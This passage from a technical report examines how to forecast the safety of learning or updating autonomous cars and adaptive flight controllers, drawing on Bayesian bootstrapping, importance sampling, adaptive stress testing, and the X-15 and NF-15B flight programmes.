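Three good updates in a row would justify 80% confidence, but it would take 98 to justify 99%. The developer would also need to establish that each update had left the car no less safe, which could take millions of miles of driving per update. Tests on recorded scenarios or in simulation might provide some of this confidence with less driving, if their results predict what happens on the road.

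*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) measures the value of old evidence in a milder case, in which a car keeps the same software but moves from winter to summer driving. The move lowers the share of difficult scenarios from 14% to 9%. With 90% confidence that summer is no worse, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replaced about 120 summer ones. The benefit also levelled off. With 200 summer scenarios, adding 1,000 winter ones raised confidence in the safety claim from 84% to only 90%. The paper leaves software updates to future work, and the ratio of about eight winter scenarios to one summer scenario should not be assumed to hold for a new policy.

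Another option is to start with a more limited forecast. When a new type of airliner enters service, nobody has enough evidence to predict how it will perform over its whole life. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that the regulator initially needs confidence only in, say, a small fleet's first six months of operation. If those months pass without a failure, they support a forecast for the next six months with more aircraft. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini call this *confidence bootstrapping* and have developed a conservative Bayesian version for self-driving cars. According to Salako and Muhammad, it ties each stage of deployment to a lower limit on the probability of failure-free operation up to a finite horizon. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) reports their view that the practice is inevitable, because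 any safety claim made before deployment has a real chance of being wrong.

How much bootstrapping can achieve depends on the assessor's prior knowledge. An assessor who starts with none can expect a 95% chance of completing the next stage without a failure only if that stage is no longer than one nineteenth of the failure-free distance so far. Growing from 1 million miles to 275 million this way takes about 110 stages, and the chance of completing all of them without a failure is only one in 275. Another assessor might start with 90% confidence that the car will practically never fail, and assume the worst about the other 10%. After any failure-free distance, this assessor can expect at least a 97% chance of driving the same distance again without a failure, and about a 93% chance of driving ten times that distance.

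Bootstrapping assumes that the vehicle will behave in the next stage as it did in the last. If it is updated between stages, the assessor again needs a value for $\phi$. For a vehicle that updates weekly, the assessor would need one every week.

Even so, a fairly short record can rule out a large deterioration. In the earlier invented example, a year of learning has a 1% chance of producing a policy that fails once in 10,000 hours, and otherwise produces one that fails once in 100 million. After 30,000 failure-free hours with the new policy, the chance that it is the bad one falls from 1% to about 0.05%, and the expected failure rate falls from one in a million hours to about one in 17 million. If the policy is bad, though, it will probably fail about three times during those hours, so the developer would want human safety drivers in the cars.

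A fleet of 1,000 cars that share one policy and drive ten hours a day can complete such a trial in three days. A car that learns by itself would need more than eight years, and its policy would change many times in that period. Miles driven by other cars whose policies have developed differently can't count toward its trial.

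## Simulation experiments

A simulator can run a policy for millions of hours before anyone installs it on a vehicle. It can also start many copies of a vehicle from the same policy and let each one learn separately, which would be far too expensive on real roads. The results are reliable only to the extent that the simulated world matches the real one.

The simulator needs a model of the surroundings, a model of the sensors' errors, and the policy. Each run starts from a randomly drawn situation, such as a slower car 40 m ahead. The sensor model adds a random error to what the vehicle perceives, the policy chooses an action, and the model of the surroundings advances the simulation by a fraction of a second. This cycle repeats until the journey ends or the vehicle crashes. In *Monte Carlo simulation*, the standard approach, engineers repeat the run many times with new random draws. The trajectories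 are a sample from $P(\tau \mid \theta)$, and the share that end in a crash estimates the crash probability.

### Encounter models for aircraft

An *encounter model* describes statistically how two aircraft come close to each other. It gives each aircraft a starting position, a speed and a series of manoeuvres for about the last minute before their closest approach. Engineers simulate the same encounter with and without a collision avoidance system to measure how much the system helps. In the 1980s and 1990s, several organisations tested the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) in millions of such encounters before the United States made it compulsory on larger transport aircraft.

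Pilotless aircraft must also avoid gliders, balloons and paragliders, which rarely carry the transponders that would reveal their position. In *Encounter Models for Unconventional Aircraft*, Edwards, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2009) built nine models of such traffic at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory from more than 96,000 recorded tracks. Most were satellite-navigation tracks that pilots had uploaded to websites.

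The models are *Bayesian networks*, which store the probability of each variable given the variables that influence it. The paraglider model, for example, makes airspeed depend on altitude. Paragliders flew at 25 knots or more 2% of the time below 1,200 feet and 28% of the time above 5,000 feet, according to the model's tables, which summarise about 86,000 hours of flight. A model that sampled speed and altitude independently would put too many fast paragliders near the ground. One network samples the starting conditions, and another samples the turn rate, climb rate and acceleration for the next second based on the current ones. Sampling repeatedly from the latter network produces a whole flight path.

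To turn simulated encounters into a risk per flight hour, Edwards and colleagues use

$$\lambda = \rho\,\bar V\,P(\text{near collision} \mid \text{encounter})$$

Here $\rho$ is the number of aircraft per cubic nautical mile, and $\bar V$ is the volume of new airspace that an imaginary cylinder around the aircraft sweeps through per hour. A near mid-air collision means passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. With invented values of 0.001 for $\rho$, 100 for $\bar V$ and 0.0002 for the probability, the aircraft would have one near mid-air collision in 50,000 hours.

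The uploaded tracks show how paragliders fly but not how many are in the air, so $\rho$ has to come from a separate survey. Many pilots had submitted their tracks to competitions, and ordinary flights may differ from competition flights. The data were also very uneven, with only ten hours for hot-air balloons and six for airships. The airship model was still changing noticeably as data were added, and the team advised caution in using it.

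The choice of simulated encounters can affect estimated risk more than the choice of avoidance system. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) compares the aircraft collision avoidance system TCAS with a version of its successor, ACAS X. In about 6 million encounters from a Lincoln Laboratory model, the chance of a near collision was 2.2 in 10,000 with TCAS and 1.7 in 10,000 with ACAS X. In another set of 100,000 encounters, the figures were 411 and 187 in 10,000. ACAS X was safer in both sets, but its estimated risk was more than 100 times higher in the second.

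### Road hazards and perception errors for cars

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* describes driving as random movement among eight states, defined by whether the car is at an intersection or between intersections, fast or slow, and braking or not. Braking represents the presence of a hazard. Most of the rates at which the car moves between states come from recorded human driving. When a hazard appears, the perception system may overlook it or the policy may respond wrongly, and either mistake can cause an accident. The model is simple enough to solve numerically, without random simulation runs.

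With a perfect policy and a perception system that overlooked one hazard in 1,000, the chance of a serious accident was about 0.1% over 9,100 hours, roughly a year of non-stop driving. With perfect perception and a policy failure rate of $10^{-5}$, it was about 1.2%. The paper concludes that safety is very sensitive to the policy's reliability. But the comparison doesn't show which component is the greater danger in a real car, because the researchers assumed both failure figures, and the perception figure is a probability per hazard while the policy figure is a rate over time. The model is more useful for deciding what to measure. For example, the delay in noticing an overlooked hazard had little effect, so a rough estimate of it is enough.

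In *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment*, Moss, Gupta and colleagues (2021) propose learning a model of perception errors from data. They first run a simulator with the full perception system and record the true positions and speeds of road users alongside the vehicle's estimates. A neural network then learns how the distribution of errors depends on the situation; for example, a distant pedestrian is harder to locate than a near one. Later runs draw errors from this network, which is much faster than generating and processing camera images. If a policy update also changes the perception system, the developer has to fit the error model again.

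### Why plain sampling fails

If a failure has probability $P$ in each run, the relative standard error of a plain Monte Carlo estimate from $N$ runs is about $1/\sqrt{PN}$. A relative standard error of 10% therefore requires about 100 observed failures, or 100 million runs if the failure probability is one in a million.

*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) shows how many runs it can take to collect rare collisions, even in a very simple simulator with one self-driving car and one other vehicle at a four-way intersection. When the other vehicle approached on the same road as the car, 707.2 million runs produced 1,028 collisions, or 1.45 per million. When it came from the opposite direction, 2.5 million runs produced 1,892 collisions, a rate about 500 times higher. The full set of simulations took three weeks on a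 computer cluster, during which a car that updated its policy every week would have changed three times.

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) explains *subset simulation*, which breaks a rare event into more frequent steps. Suppose a car comes within 5 m of a pedestrian on 1% of journeys, 1% of those approaches come within 1 m, and 1% of those end in a collision. An engineer can estimate each probability from a few thousand runs, starting each new set from the dangerous runs of the previous one. Multiplying the three probabilities gives a collision probability of one in a million per journey.

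### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* makes dangerous situations more common in the simulator and then corrects for having done so. Let $x$ be everything random in a run, $p(x)$ its probability density in normal conditions, and $q(x)$ the density from which the simulator actually draws. The estimate of the failure probability is

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{\text{run } i \text{ fails}\}\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

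In an invented example, the car ahead brakes hard on one approach in 10,000, and the self-driving car hits it on 1% of those occasions, so the crash probability is one in a million. An engineer makes the car ahead brake hard in half of 10,000 runs and gets about 50 crashes. Hard braking is now 5,000 times too common, so the engineer weights each crash by 1/5,000. The estimate is $50/(5{,}000 \times 10{,}000)$, again one in a million. Plain sampling would have needed about 50 million runs to produce as many crashes.

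The correction works only if $q$ gives some probability to everything that can cause a failure, a condition set out in *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025). If the engineer's altered traffic contains no cyclists, the estimate will leave out every crash with a cyclist. Giving cyclists a tiny probability satisfies the condition but hardly helps, because a few thousand runs will probably still contain none. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) warns that the method can fail when $q$ covers the important cases poorly. In that case, the estimate may look precise even though it misses most of the risk.

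### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive stress testing* uses reinforcement learning to find likely ways for a vehicle to fail. A search program controls the random disturbances, such as sensor errors or other drivers' movements, while the vehicle's policy stays fixed. The search goes as follows:

1. At each time step, the program chooses a disturbance $x_t$ and receives a reward of $\log p(x_t)$, which is higher for more probable disturbances.
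2. The simulator applies the disturbance, the vehicle responds, and the situation moves forward.
3. If the run ends without a failure, the program receives a penalty that grows with the distance by which the vehicle missed one.
4. The program repeats the run many times and learns which disturbances earn the highest total reward.

Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the program favours the most probable path to a failure. Without this preference, it could always produce a crash by making an oncoming car swerve at the last moment.

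Lee and colleagues applied adaptive stress testing to prototypes of ACAS X. They searched 100 two-aircraft encounters and found a near collision in 18. Plain sampling with the same computing time found none. With three aircraft, they found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of these, all three aircraft received conflicting coordination messages and the same climb-rate instruction, so they got no further apart vertically. The ACAS X developers already knew of this fault, which is some evidence that the search finds real problems. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars.

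The program chose the pilots' movements to cause collisions, so the 18% is not a collision probability. Adaptive stress testing produces examples of failures, but a forecaster still needs importance sampling or a similar method to estimate how often they will happen.

### Results from driving studies

Moss and colleagues combined these parts into an end-to-end risk assessment. They simulated six situations that often lead to crashes, such as merging onto a highway and stopping for a pedestrian. One test used the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following traffic, with 1,000 runs for each of five random seeds. At a crossing intersection, random disturbances caused crashes in 0.54% of runs, while adaptive stress testing caused crashes in 34% of runs.

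They then compared three simple driving policies, using a search trained to find failures faster. A risk score combined how easily each policy failed with how fast the vehicles were closing at impact.

| Policy | Search runs with a crash | Risk score, ease of failure weighted tenfold | Risk score, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | 88% | 74 | 13 |
| Princeton driver model | 72% | 49 | 10 |
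| Planner that optimises a short way ahead | 33% | 39 | 23 |

The planner crashed least often, but its average closing speed was more than twice that of the others. It ranks as the safest or the riskiest policy, depending on which of the two sets of weights is used. The crash percentages come from a search for crashes, so an insurer could not use them as accident rates.

Failures were much harder to find in a commercial system. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested the planner of a self-driving truck in a highway cut-in, with random errors in the perceived position of the nearest vehicle. The truck never crashed in 2,000 plain runs. By the $3/p$ rule for clean records, this rules out only failure rates above about one in 670 runs.

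After 1,000 training runs, adaptive stress testing produced a collision in 94.6% of 300 further runs. A second method, which trains a generative model on the most dangerous runs found so far, produced collisions in only 3.1%. But its failures were more varied, and the errors behind them were about as probable as those in plain sampling. In four of the second method's nine collisions, the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically could. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

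They base the size of the simulated errors on a requirement for the sensors, and argue that a truck whose sensors meet it should be at least as safe as the simulated one. This may not hold if real errors persist, because their model draws a new error at each time step, so errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. A sensor that places a car 1 m too far to the left for three seconds could be more dangerous than one with larger but brief errors.

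In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the clearest estimate of a crash rate per mile. They tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, in a simulated town with intersections and roundabouts, in good weather and at up to 30 miles an hour. They made the surrounding vehicles manoeuvre dangerously more often than human drivers do, and corrected for this with importance sampling. Their estimate was $3.01 \times 10^{-3}$ crashes per mile, or about one every 330 miles, which is about 1,000 times the human rate.

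A separate test covered 14 basic skills, with between 33 and 99 cases per skill and three runs of each case. Autoware passed six. It avoided every vehicle that cut in front of it, but it collided in 79% of the cases in which a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk. The tests also showed that Autoware could stop unexpectedly at certain roundabouts. Its developers have since fixed this, so the estimated crash rate may already be out of date.

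### When the policy learns

These studies all tested fixed policies. Moss and colleagues, for instance, used five seeds to vary the failure search, not the training of a policy. To forecast how a learning system will behave, a developer has to repeat the learning as well as the driving. One suitable design would combine five random seeds, four orders of experience (such as winter before summer, or the reverse) and five environments, giving 100 learning histories.

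The number of histories can matter more than the number of journeys. Suppose a developer simulates $K$ histories and drives each final policy on $M$ journeys. If $\bar P$ is the average crash probability and $c$ is the standard deviation between policies divided by that average, the relative error of the estimate is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{c^2}{K} + \frac{1}{KM\bar P}}$$

With a crash probability of one in a million and $c = 1$, simulating 100 million journeys gives an error of 33% if they are split equally across ten histories, and 14% if they are split equally across a hundred. Importance sampling reduces only the second term, so even a perfect estimate for each of ten policies would leave an error of 32%.

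The repeated training runs described earlier suggest that $c$ can be large, because the random seed alone could greatly change a driving network's success rate. But those experiments measured success on ordinary journeys and trained new networks instead of updating one already in service. It isn't clear that anyone has combined repeated learning with an estimate of rare crashes for a road vehicle.

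The results of a failure search on one version of a policy also may not apply to the next. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side in 2,700 simulated encounters and searched for cases where only one of them failed. They found 10 encounters where only ACAS X failed and 22 where only TCAS failed. ACAS X is safer overall, but it sometimes alerts later to avoid unnecessary warnings, and in a few encounters that was too late. A list of TCAS's failures would not have included these cases. The two systems are separate designs, not one policy before and after learning, but a developer could use the same search to compare a policy with its update.

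Reusing an importance-sampling distribution $q$ after an update is even riskier. Suppose the update creates a new kind of crash with a probability of one in a million, and the old $q$ produces it once in 100 million runs. A study of 10,000 runs will almost certainly miss it, and the update will appear as safe as before. Replaying old failures on the new policy takes little compute and can show whether known faults have returned, but finding new ones requires a new search.

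### Hazards that nobody recorded

A full forecast for a learning vehicle needs several kinds of data.

| Part of the simulation | Data needed |
|---|---|
| Surroundings | Movements of other traffic, its density, and how often each condition occurs |
| Sensor errors | True and perceived positions at the same moments, including how long errors last |
| Learning | The real update procedure and realistic experience for it to learn from |
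| Changes before the horizon | Trends in roads, traffic and human behaviour |
| Validation | Crashes and near misses, with the miles driven in each condition |

The main weakness of simulation is that a model fitted to recordings leaves out whatever nobody recorded. In the data behind *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, 7 of the 56 possible changes of state never occurred. Some of these are physically impossible, but others may only be rare, and it is impossible to tell which from the counts alone. The rate at which a car driving fast through an intersection starts to brake was estimated from just two observations. A policy that keeps learning makes the problem worse, because it may start to drive in ways that lead to situations missing from the recordings.

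Researchers usually check a simulator against logged events. Liu and colleagues simulated ordinary human traffic and got 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in five years of Michigan records. The mix of crash types was also similar. This is good evidence that the simulated drivers behave realistically towards each other, but it doesn't show how people would react to an unfamiliar self-driving car or whether the simulated sensors' errors are realistic.

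Comparing simulated crash rates with real ones can expose a poor model. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) compared a bell curve with a heavier-tailed curve, the shifted power law, as descriptions of random driving behaviour. Simulations using the bell curve produced significantly too few crashes, while the shifted power law gave a crash rate that did not differ significantly from the real one.

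Biases in recordings also carry over into simulations. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) generated crashes from recorded city driving and found that the crash types broadly matched real crash data. However, lane-change conflicts were more frequent in the generated scenarios because the recordings contained many vehicles in adjacent lanes.

Some studies skip these checks. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* criticises work that reports failure rates without evidence that they reflect real outcomes. It also describes a set of 52 test scenarios of which only four were really distinct. The others differed only in objects that did not affect how the car should drive.

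A forecaster can widen the forecast to allow for errors in the model. One way is to run the simulation under every model that fits the records about equally well and report the lowest and highest failure rates. This range accounts for disagreement among known models but not for hazards that all of them leave out.

Real driving can put a limit on how often dangerous situations missing from the simulator occur. Suppose a simulator predicts one crash per 10 million miles, and the developer's cars have driven 3 million miles without meeting such a situation. By the $3/p$ rule, these situations could still occur as often as once per million miles. If each one caused a crash, the total would be 1.1 crashes per million miles, 11 times the simulated rate. More real driving would reduce this figure, but more simulation would not. Many of the old miles would remain useful after a policy update, because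 how often these situations occur depends more on the roads than on how the car responds. The old miles would be less useful if the new policy took the car to different places or changed how other drivers behaved around it.

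## Trials of aircraft and cars that learned while operating

Trials in the air or in traffic expose a learning vehicle to hazards that its designers left out of the simulator, and so can test forecasts of its behaviour directly. The best-documented trials are of research aircraft that NASA flew with a pilot on board. The engineers mostly predicted the behaviour of these aircraft as single values or safe limits, and seldom gave probabilities.

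### The X-15's self-adjusting gain

The X-15 was a rocket aircraft that could climb above nearly all of the atmosphere, so its control surfaces could go from very effective to almost useless and back within a flight of about 12 minutes. One of the three X-15s had an adaptive controller, the MH-96, which adjusted its own gains in pitch, roll and yaw.

According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the controller compared the aircraft's rate of rotation with the rate an ideal aircraft would have shown for the same stick movement, and multiplied the difference by the gain. It raised the gain until the system began a small, steady oscillation, called a *limit cycle*, at the edge of instability. It then adjusted the gain to keep that oscillation below a preset size. In this way the controller found the highest gain the aircraft could take, called the critical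 gain, without measuring speed or altitude. Each gain had a fixed maximum and minimum.

Engineers tested the real hardware on a ground simulator before the first flight and found several faults. During simulated re-entry, for example, the gain stayed at its maximum after the air had thickened, because slack in the control linkages hid the oscillation that should have caused the controller to lower it, and the pilot's stick then shook. The engineers limited the speed of the actuators and made the gain fall faster. Further simulator work suggested that the controller could cope with large changes in the aircraft's aerodynamics, including some that would have made the aircraft impossible to fly without the controller.

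That result applied to a controller running near its critical gain, but in flight the gain was mostly above or below that level. Pilot commands, turbulence and electrical noise pushed the gain down, while slack in the linkages let it drift too high. Pilots usually didn't notice. They rated the adaptive aircraft about the same as the two X-15s with fixed gains, except in thin air, where they preferred the adaptive one.

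The simulations correctly predicted a more serious problem. Large commands could require the control surfaces to move faster than their limit of 26 degrees per second, and the engineers recognised before the flights that the aircraft might then go out of control. On two flights it briefly became uncontrollable in roll. The same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll, so a large pitch command could use up all the available movement. The large signals also hid the oscillation that regulated the gain, so the gain rose when it should have fallen. NASA gives no forecast of how often this would occur.

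Reliability models predicted that the adaptive system's equipment would have a mean time between failures of 200 hours. Its 65 flights add up to about 13 hours of free flight, so about 0.07 failures would be expected, but two lasting failures affected its performance. The forecast looks poor, though the system presumably also ran on the ground and under the bomber's wing, and those hours should count too. NASA described the reliability as excellent because backup channels had hidden most faults from the pilots.

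### The 1967 accident

The adaptive X-15 broke up on 15 November 1967, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, trace the start of the accident to an experiment in a wing-tip pod. Starting one minute after launch, arcing in the experiment's motor disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Managers had not required environmental tests of the equipment because they did not consider it critical to the flight.

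The aircraft drifted off its heading and went into a spin at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound, according to *The X-15 3-65 Accident*. It came out of the spin after three turns, in an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later, the adaptive controller entered a limit cycle that drove the control surfaces back and forth to the ends of their travel. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that.

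Oscillation of the MH-96 controller destroyed the aircraft just after it had recovered from a spin, although the controller did not start the accident. Barshi and colleagues note that the MH-96 had a known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain. They also conclude that Adams forgot to disengage it when he switched to manual control, and that disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillation. This safeguard depended on his memory when his workload was very high, partly because of an ambiguous display, and ground controllers kept telling him that the flight looked good.

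A forecast based on the aerodynamics and the gain rule would have left out the electrical fault. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, later reproduced the controller's behaviour on that flight in a detailed simulation and proposed a replacement that they could prove stable. Their work shows that the model contained the right physics, but reproducing a known accident is much easier than predicting one. NASA has since borrowed from the X-15 design for the adaptive control of its Space Launch System rocket, according to its article *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*.

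*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* calls this the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control. One loss in 65 flights gives a 95% interval for the loss rate of about 0.04% to 8.3% per flight. Even this wide interval assumes that every flight carried the same risk, but the risk varied because the engineers kept modifying the aircraft and the faulty experiment was running at high altitude for the first time.

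### A neural network on a modified F-15

NASA's next major programme put neural networks into the flight controls of a modified F-15 fighter to help a pilot keep control after damage or a failure. According to SpaceNews, the first version ran an algorithm that estimated the aircraft's characteristics without acting on them, along with a network that learned during flight. In 2006, a second version let networks change how the aircraft handled.

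*Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, by Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, describes three small networks, one each for pitch, roll and yaw. A conventional controller steered the aircraft toward an ideal response, and the networks added corrections when the aircraft deviated from it. These networks were much simpler than the deep networks in self-driving cars. The pitch network had only seven weights, and its output was a weighted sum of its inputs.

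Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, gives the learning rule:

$$\dot W = -G\big(U_{\text{err}}B + L\,|U_{\text{err}}|\,W\big)$$

Here $W$ holds the weights, $B$ the inputs and $U_{\text{err}}$ the controller's current error. $G$ sets the speed of learning, and $L$ pulls the weights back towards zero. The computer applied the rule 80 times a second. It ignored errors inside a "dead zone" so the networks would not keep adapting to trivial ones. To set the width of this zone, engineers flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres in the simulator with no failures and added 20% to the errors they observed.

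The networks ran on a single computer with no backup, so the engineers fitted a runtime monitor called a floating limiter. A correction could change freely inside a narrow window, and the window could drift slowly to follow a lasting change such as a damaged tail. A correction that moved too fast reached the edge of the window, where the limiter slowed it down. If it stayed at the edge too long or passed a fixed outer limit, the system disengaged. The pilot also had three ways to switch the system off. The limiter caused no unnecessary shutdowns in normal flying, though it disengaged the system a few times in aggressive manoeuvres.

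The engineers took a separate precaution against structural damage, because a controller that compensates for a failed control surface can put unusual loads on the others. They had a model of these loads but could not fit it into the flight computer, so they restricted the flights to manoeuvres in which the model predicted loads of no more than 70% of the design limit, and monitored the loads from the ground. They later had to adjust the model after comparing it with flight data. If the model had been on board, they would have had to change and retest the flight software with each adjustment.

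### Predictions compared with flights

The team simulated failures in flight by changing how the canards (small wings near the nose) responded to the aircraft's angle to the airflow, or by locking one side of the tail in place. They introduced the mildest failures first and tested each one with the networks off, then on. Bomben and colleagues compared several predictions with the results.

| Prediction | Result in flight |
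|---|---|
| Structural loads stay within 70% of the design limit | Mostly true, but loads on the ailerons reached 84% |
| Reversing and halving the canards' response makes handling much worse | The effect was weaker than in the simulator, so the networks had less to correct |
| Pitch damping with the tail frozen in its normal position is 0.50 to 0.72 | 0.43 |
| Freezing the tail in its normal position is milder than freezing it 2° or 4° away | In formation flight without the networks, neither pilot rated it better, and both found it more prone to oscillation |
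| The networks' weights move in the expected way | Generally true |

The range for pitch damping comes from three simulator runs, two with pilots and one automated. The flight result fell outside this range, so the range would have missed if the engineers had issued it as a forecast. The miss shows that the simulated aircraft was more heavily damped than the real one, but one flight isn't enough to estimate how often such a range would contain the flight result.

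The pilots' ratings are harder to interpret because the pilots were also learning. They flew the milder failures first and got used to them before flying the more severe ones, which may partly explain the surprising result for the frozen tail. Bomben and colleagues suggest having guest pilots fly only the severe cases.

The ratings also varied too much to show whether the networks had met their goal of improving handling by one of the three official levels. On a ten-point scale where lower is better, one pilot rated large corrections in formation flight with the frozen tail at 6 on one flight and 3 on the next, both without the networks. The rating with the networks on was also 3, so they improved handling by a full level compared with the first flight but made no difference compared with the second.

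The other pilot found that, in the same failure, fine sideways control dropped to the worst level with the networks on. In several of the tail failures, the networks also made the aircraft more likely to oscillate in pitch as the pilot tried to correct it. The networks somewhat reduced unwanted motion between the axes, as the designers had expected, but the added tendency to oscillate was arguably more dangerous.

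All the handling results come from two pilots at one altitude and speed. The team tested only a small subset of the about 450 configurations the control panel allowed. Bomben and colleagues also had to tune the system a lot to make it work throughout its subsonic range, which they say "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure". A controller tuned on known failures may handle those well but not help much in a new one.

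### Weights that did not settle

Bosworth then tested larger canard failures. The main measure was the *phase margin*, which is how much extra delay, in degrees of a cycle, a control loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. With the most severe failure flown with adaptation, the networks raised the margin from 17° to 46°. With the mildest, the margin was 47° with or without them. The networks therefore helped considerably when the conventional controller was close to its limits.

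These margins apply to one learning history, in which the pilot flew a standard series of manoeuvres ending with a frequency sweep (moving the stick back and forth at increasing speed). When the pilot repeated the sweep without resetting the networks, the weights kept changing, and one reached its fixed limit. The aircraft then followed the ideal response more closely, but its loop gain had risen, which reduced its stability margin at high frequencies. Bosworth warns that further increases in gain could eventually make the aircraft's structure vibrate.

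This happened because the learning rule responds to tracking error and contains no measure of stability margin. The system therefore became less safe as its tracking improved, and a test after the first sweep would not have revealed the margin after the second. A normal flight contains no such sweep, but Bosworth thinks gusts or a sudden manoeuvre to avoid a collision could have a similar effect.

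The standard calculation of a phase margin assumes a fixed controller, so Bosworth simplified the system by setting the weights to their average over the sweep. He calls this choice somewhat arbitrary, although comparisons with weights from other moments suggested it was reasonable.

The engineers used the flight results to revise the controller. In *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, Burken, Hanson and colleagues report flying the revised version on the same aircraft. After control-surface failures, it performed better than both the earlier networks and the conventional controller alone. This supports the revised design for the failures they tested, but they already knew from the earlier flights which problems to fix.

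### Estimating confidence during flight

A pilot or monitor could respond sooner if the network's output came with an estimate of its own error. Researchers developed such tools for the F-15 programme, using Bayesian methods to put an error bar on each output. For a network whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs, the variance is

$$v = b^{\top}Cb + s^2$$

where $b$ holds the current inputs, $C$ describes the uncertainty about the weights, and $s^2$ is the variance of the noise. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the true value lies within $1.96\sqrt{v}$ of the output about 95% of the time.

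Larger inputs widen the error bar. In an invented example with one weight whose standard deviation is 0.1, an input of 2 contributes a standard deviation of 0.2, while an input of 10 contributes 1.0. A violent manoeuvre, which produces large inputs, would therefore trigger a warning even if the weight had not changed.

*Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* adds a detector for unfamiliar data. The detector separates brief disturbances from real failures by how far the data depart from normal and for how long. For one type of network, the paper also attaches a confidence measure, the validity index, to each output. In the paper's study of the F-15 system, the detector filtered out brief disturbances and recognised failures.

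These tools forecast very little of the aircraft's future behaviour. An error bar describes the correction the network is making now, whereas a pilot-induced oscillation develops over several seconds as pilot, controller and aircraft respond to one another. Each correction could stay inside its error bar while the oscillation grew. The 95% figure also assumes a normal distribution, and a simulation that makes the same assumption can't show whether it holds in flight.

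### Certifying software that adapts

Two studies for the aviation industry examined what would be needed to approve adaptive systems. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a report to the FAA by NASA and Honeywell, found that safety assurance assumes engineers can specify, predict and verify correct behaviour before operation. *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, by the companies Rockwell Collins and SIFT, describes the same assumption as a serious barrier to adaptive software.

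Wilkinson and colleagues found it extremely difficult to say how the existing software standard, DO-178, applies to adaptive systems in general, but possible to say how it applies to a specific system. They worked through the standard's objectives one by one for an example controller. They also proposed additional objectives for the whole system, because checking the code alone can't establish what the aircraft will do after the code has adapted.

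The F-15's engineers could not predict the exact weights after ten minutes of flight, but they could state the weights' limits and the conditions under which the system would disengage. An assessor could therefore try to verify the aircraft's behaviour for every correction within those limits. This would be much harder for a deep network with millions of changing weights. Even for the F-15, an assessor would have to account for the pilot, because the oscillations arose while the corrections were within their limits.

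### Learning on the road

Learning of this kind is less documented in cars. In 2018, the British company Wayve used reinforcement learning to teach a small electric car to follow a lane on a 250-metre stretch of road. Each attempt ended when the car strayed and a safety driver took over, and the learning program adjusted the driving policy to increase the distance covered before this happened. The car learned the task in well under an hour of driving.

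The trial showed that a neural network could learn a simple driving task directly on a road, but it provided very little evidence about safety. Even 100 perfect runs along that road would cover only 25 km, which by the $3/p$ rule would exclude only failure rates above about one in 8 km. The safety driver was the main protection during learning, since each attempt could run an untested policy.

Many trials with real machines, including the 2026 humanoid and drone trials described earlier, avoid this problem by finishing the learning in simulation, so they don't show how a policy would change in service.

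### Updating a policy from a remote computer

*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* reports a 2026 trial in which its method, AutoSafe, kept learning while controlling a real cart-pole. A remote workstation updated the policy while an onboard computer ran the control loop 50 times a second. This arrangement suits small vehicles, which can rarely carry enough computing power to train a network on board.

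AutoSafe mixes the learned action $a_\theta$ with a safe action $a_{\text{safe}}$ from a conventional controller:

$$a = (1-\lambda)\,a_\theta + \lambda\,a_{\text{safe}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{e^{p(1-m)}-1}{e^{p}-1}$$

The safety margin $m$ is 1 when the cart is well inside its safe region and 0 at the edge. As the margin shrinks, the learned policy's random exploration decreases and the safe controller's share $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1, giving it full control at the edge.

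The number $p$ sets how late the safe controller steps in, and AutoSafe learns it along with the policy. When the cart is halfway to the edge, the safe controller's share is about 38% if $p$ is 1 and 8% if $p$ is 5. Updates can therefore change the safeguard as well as the policy, but the safe controller still takes over at the edge.

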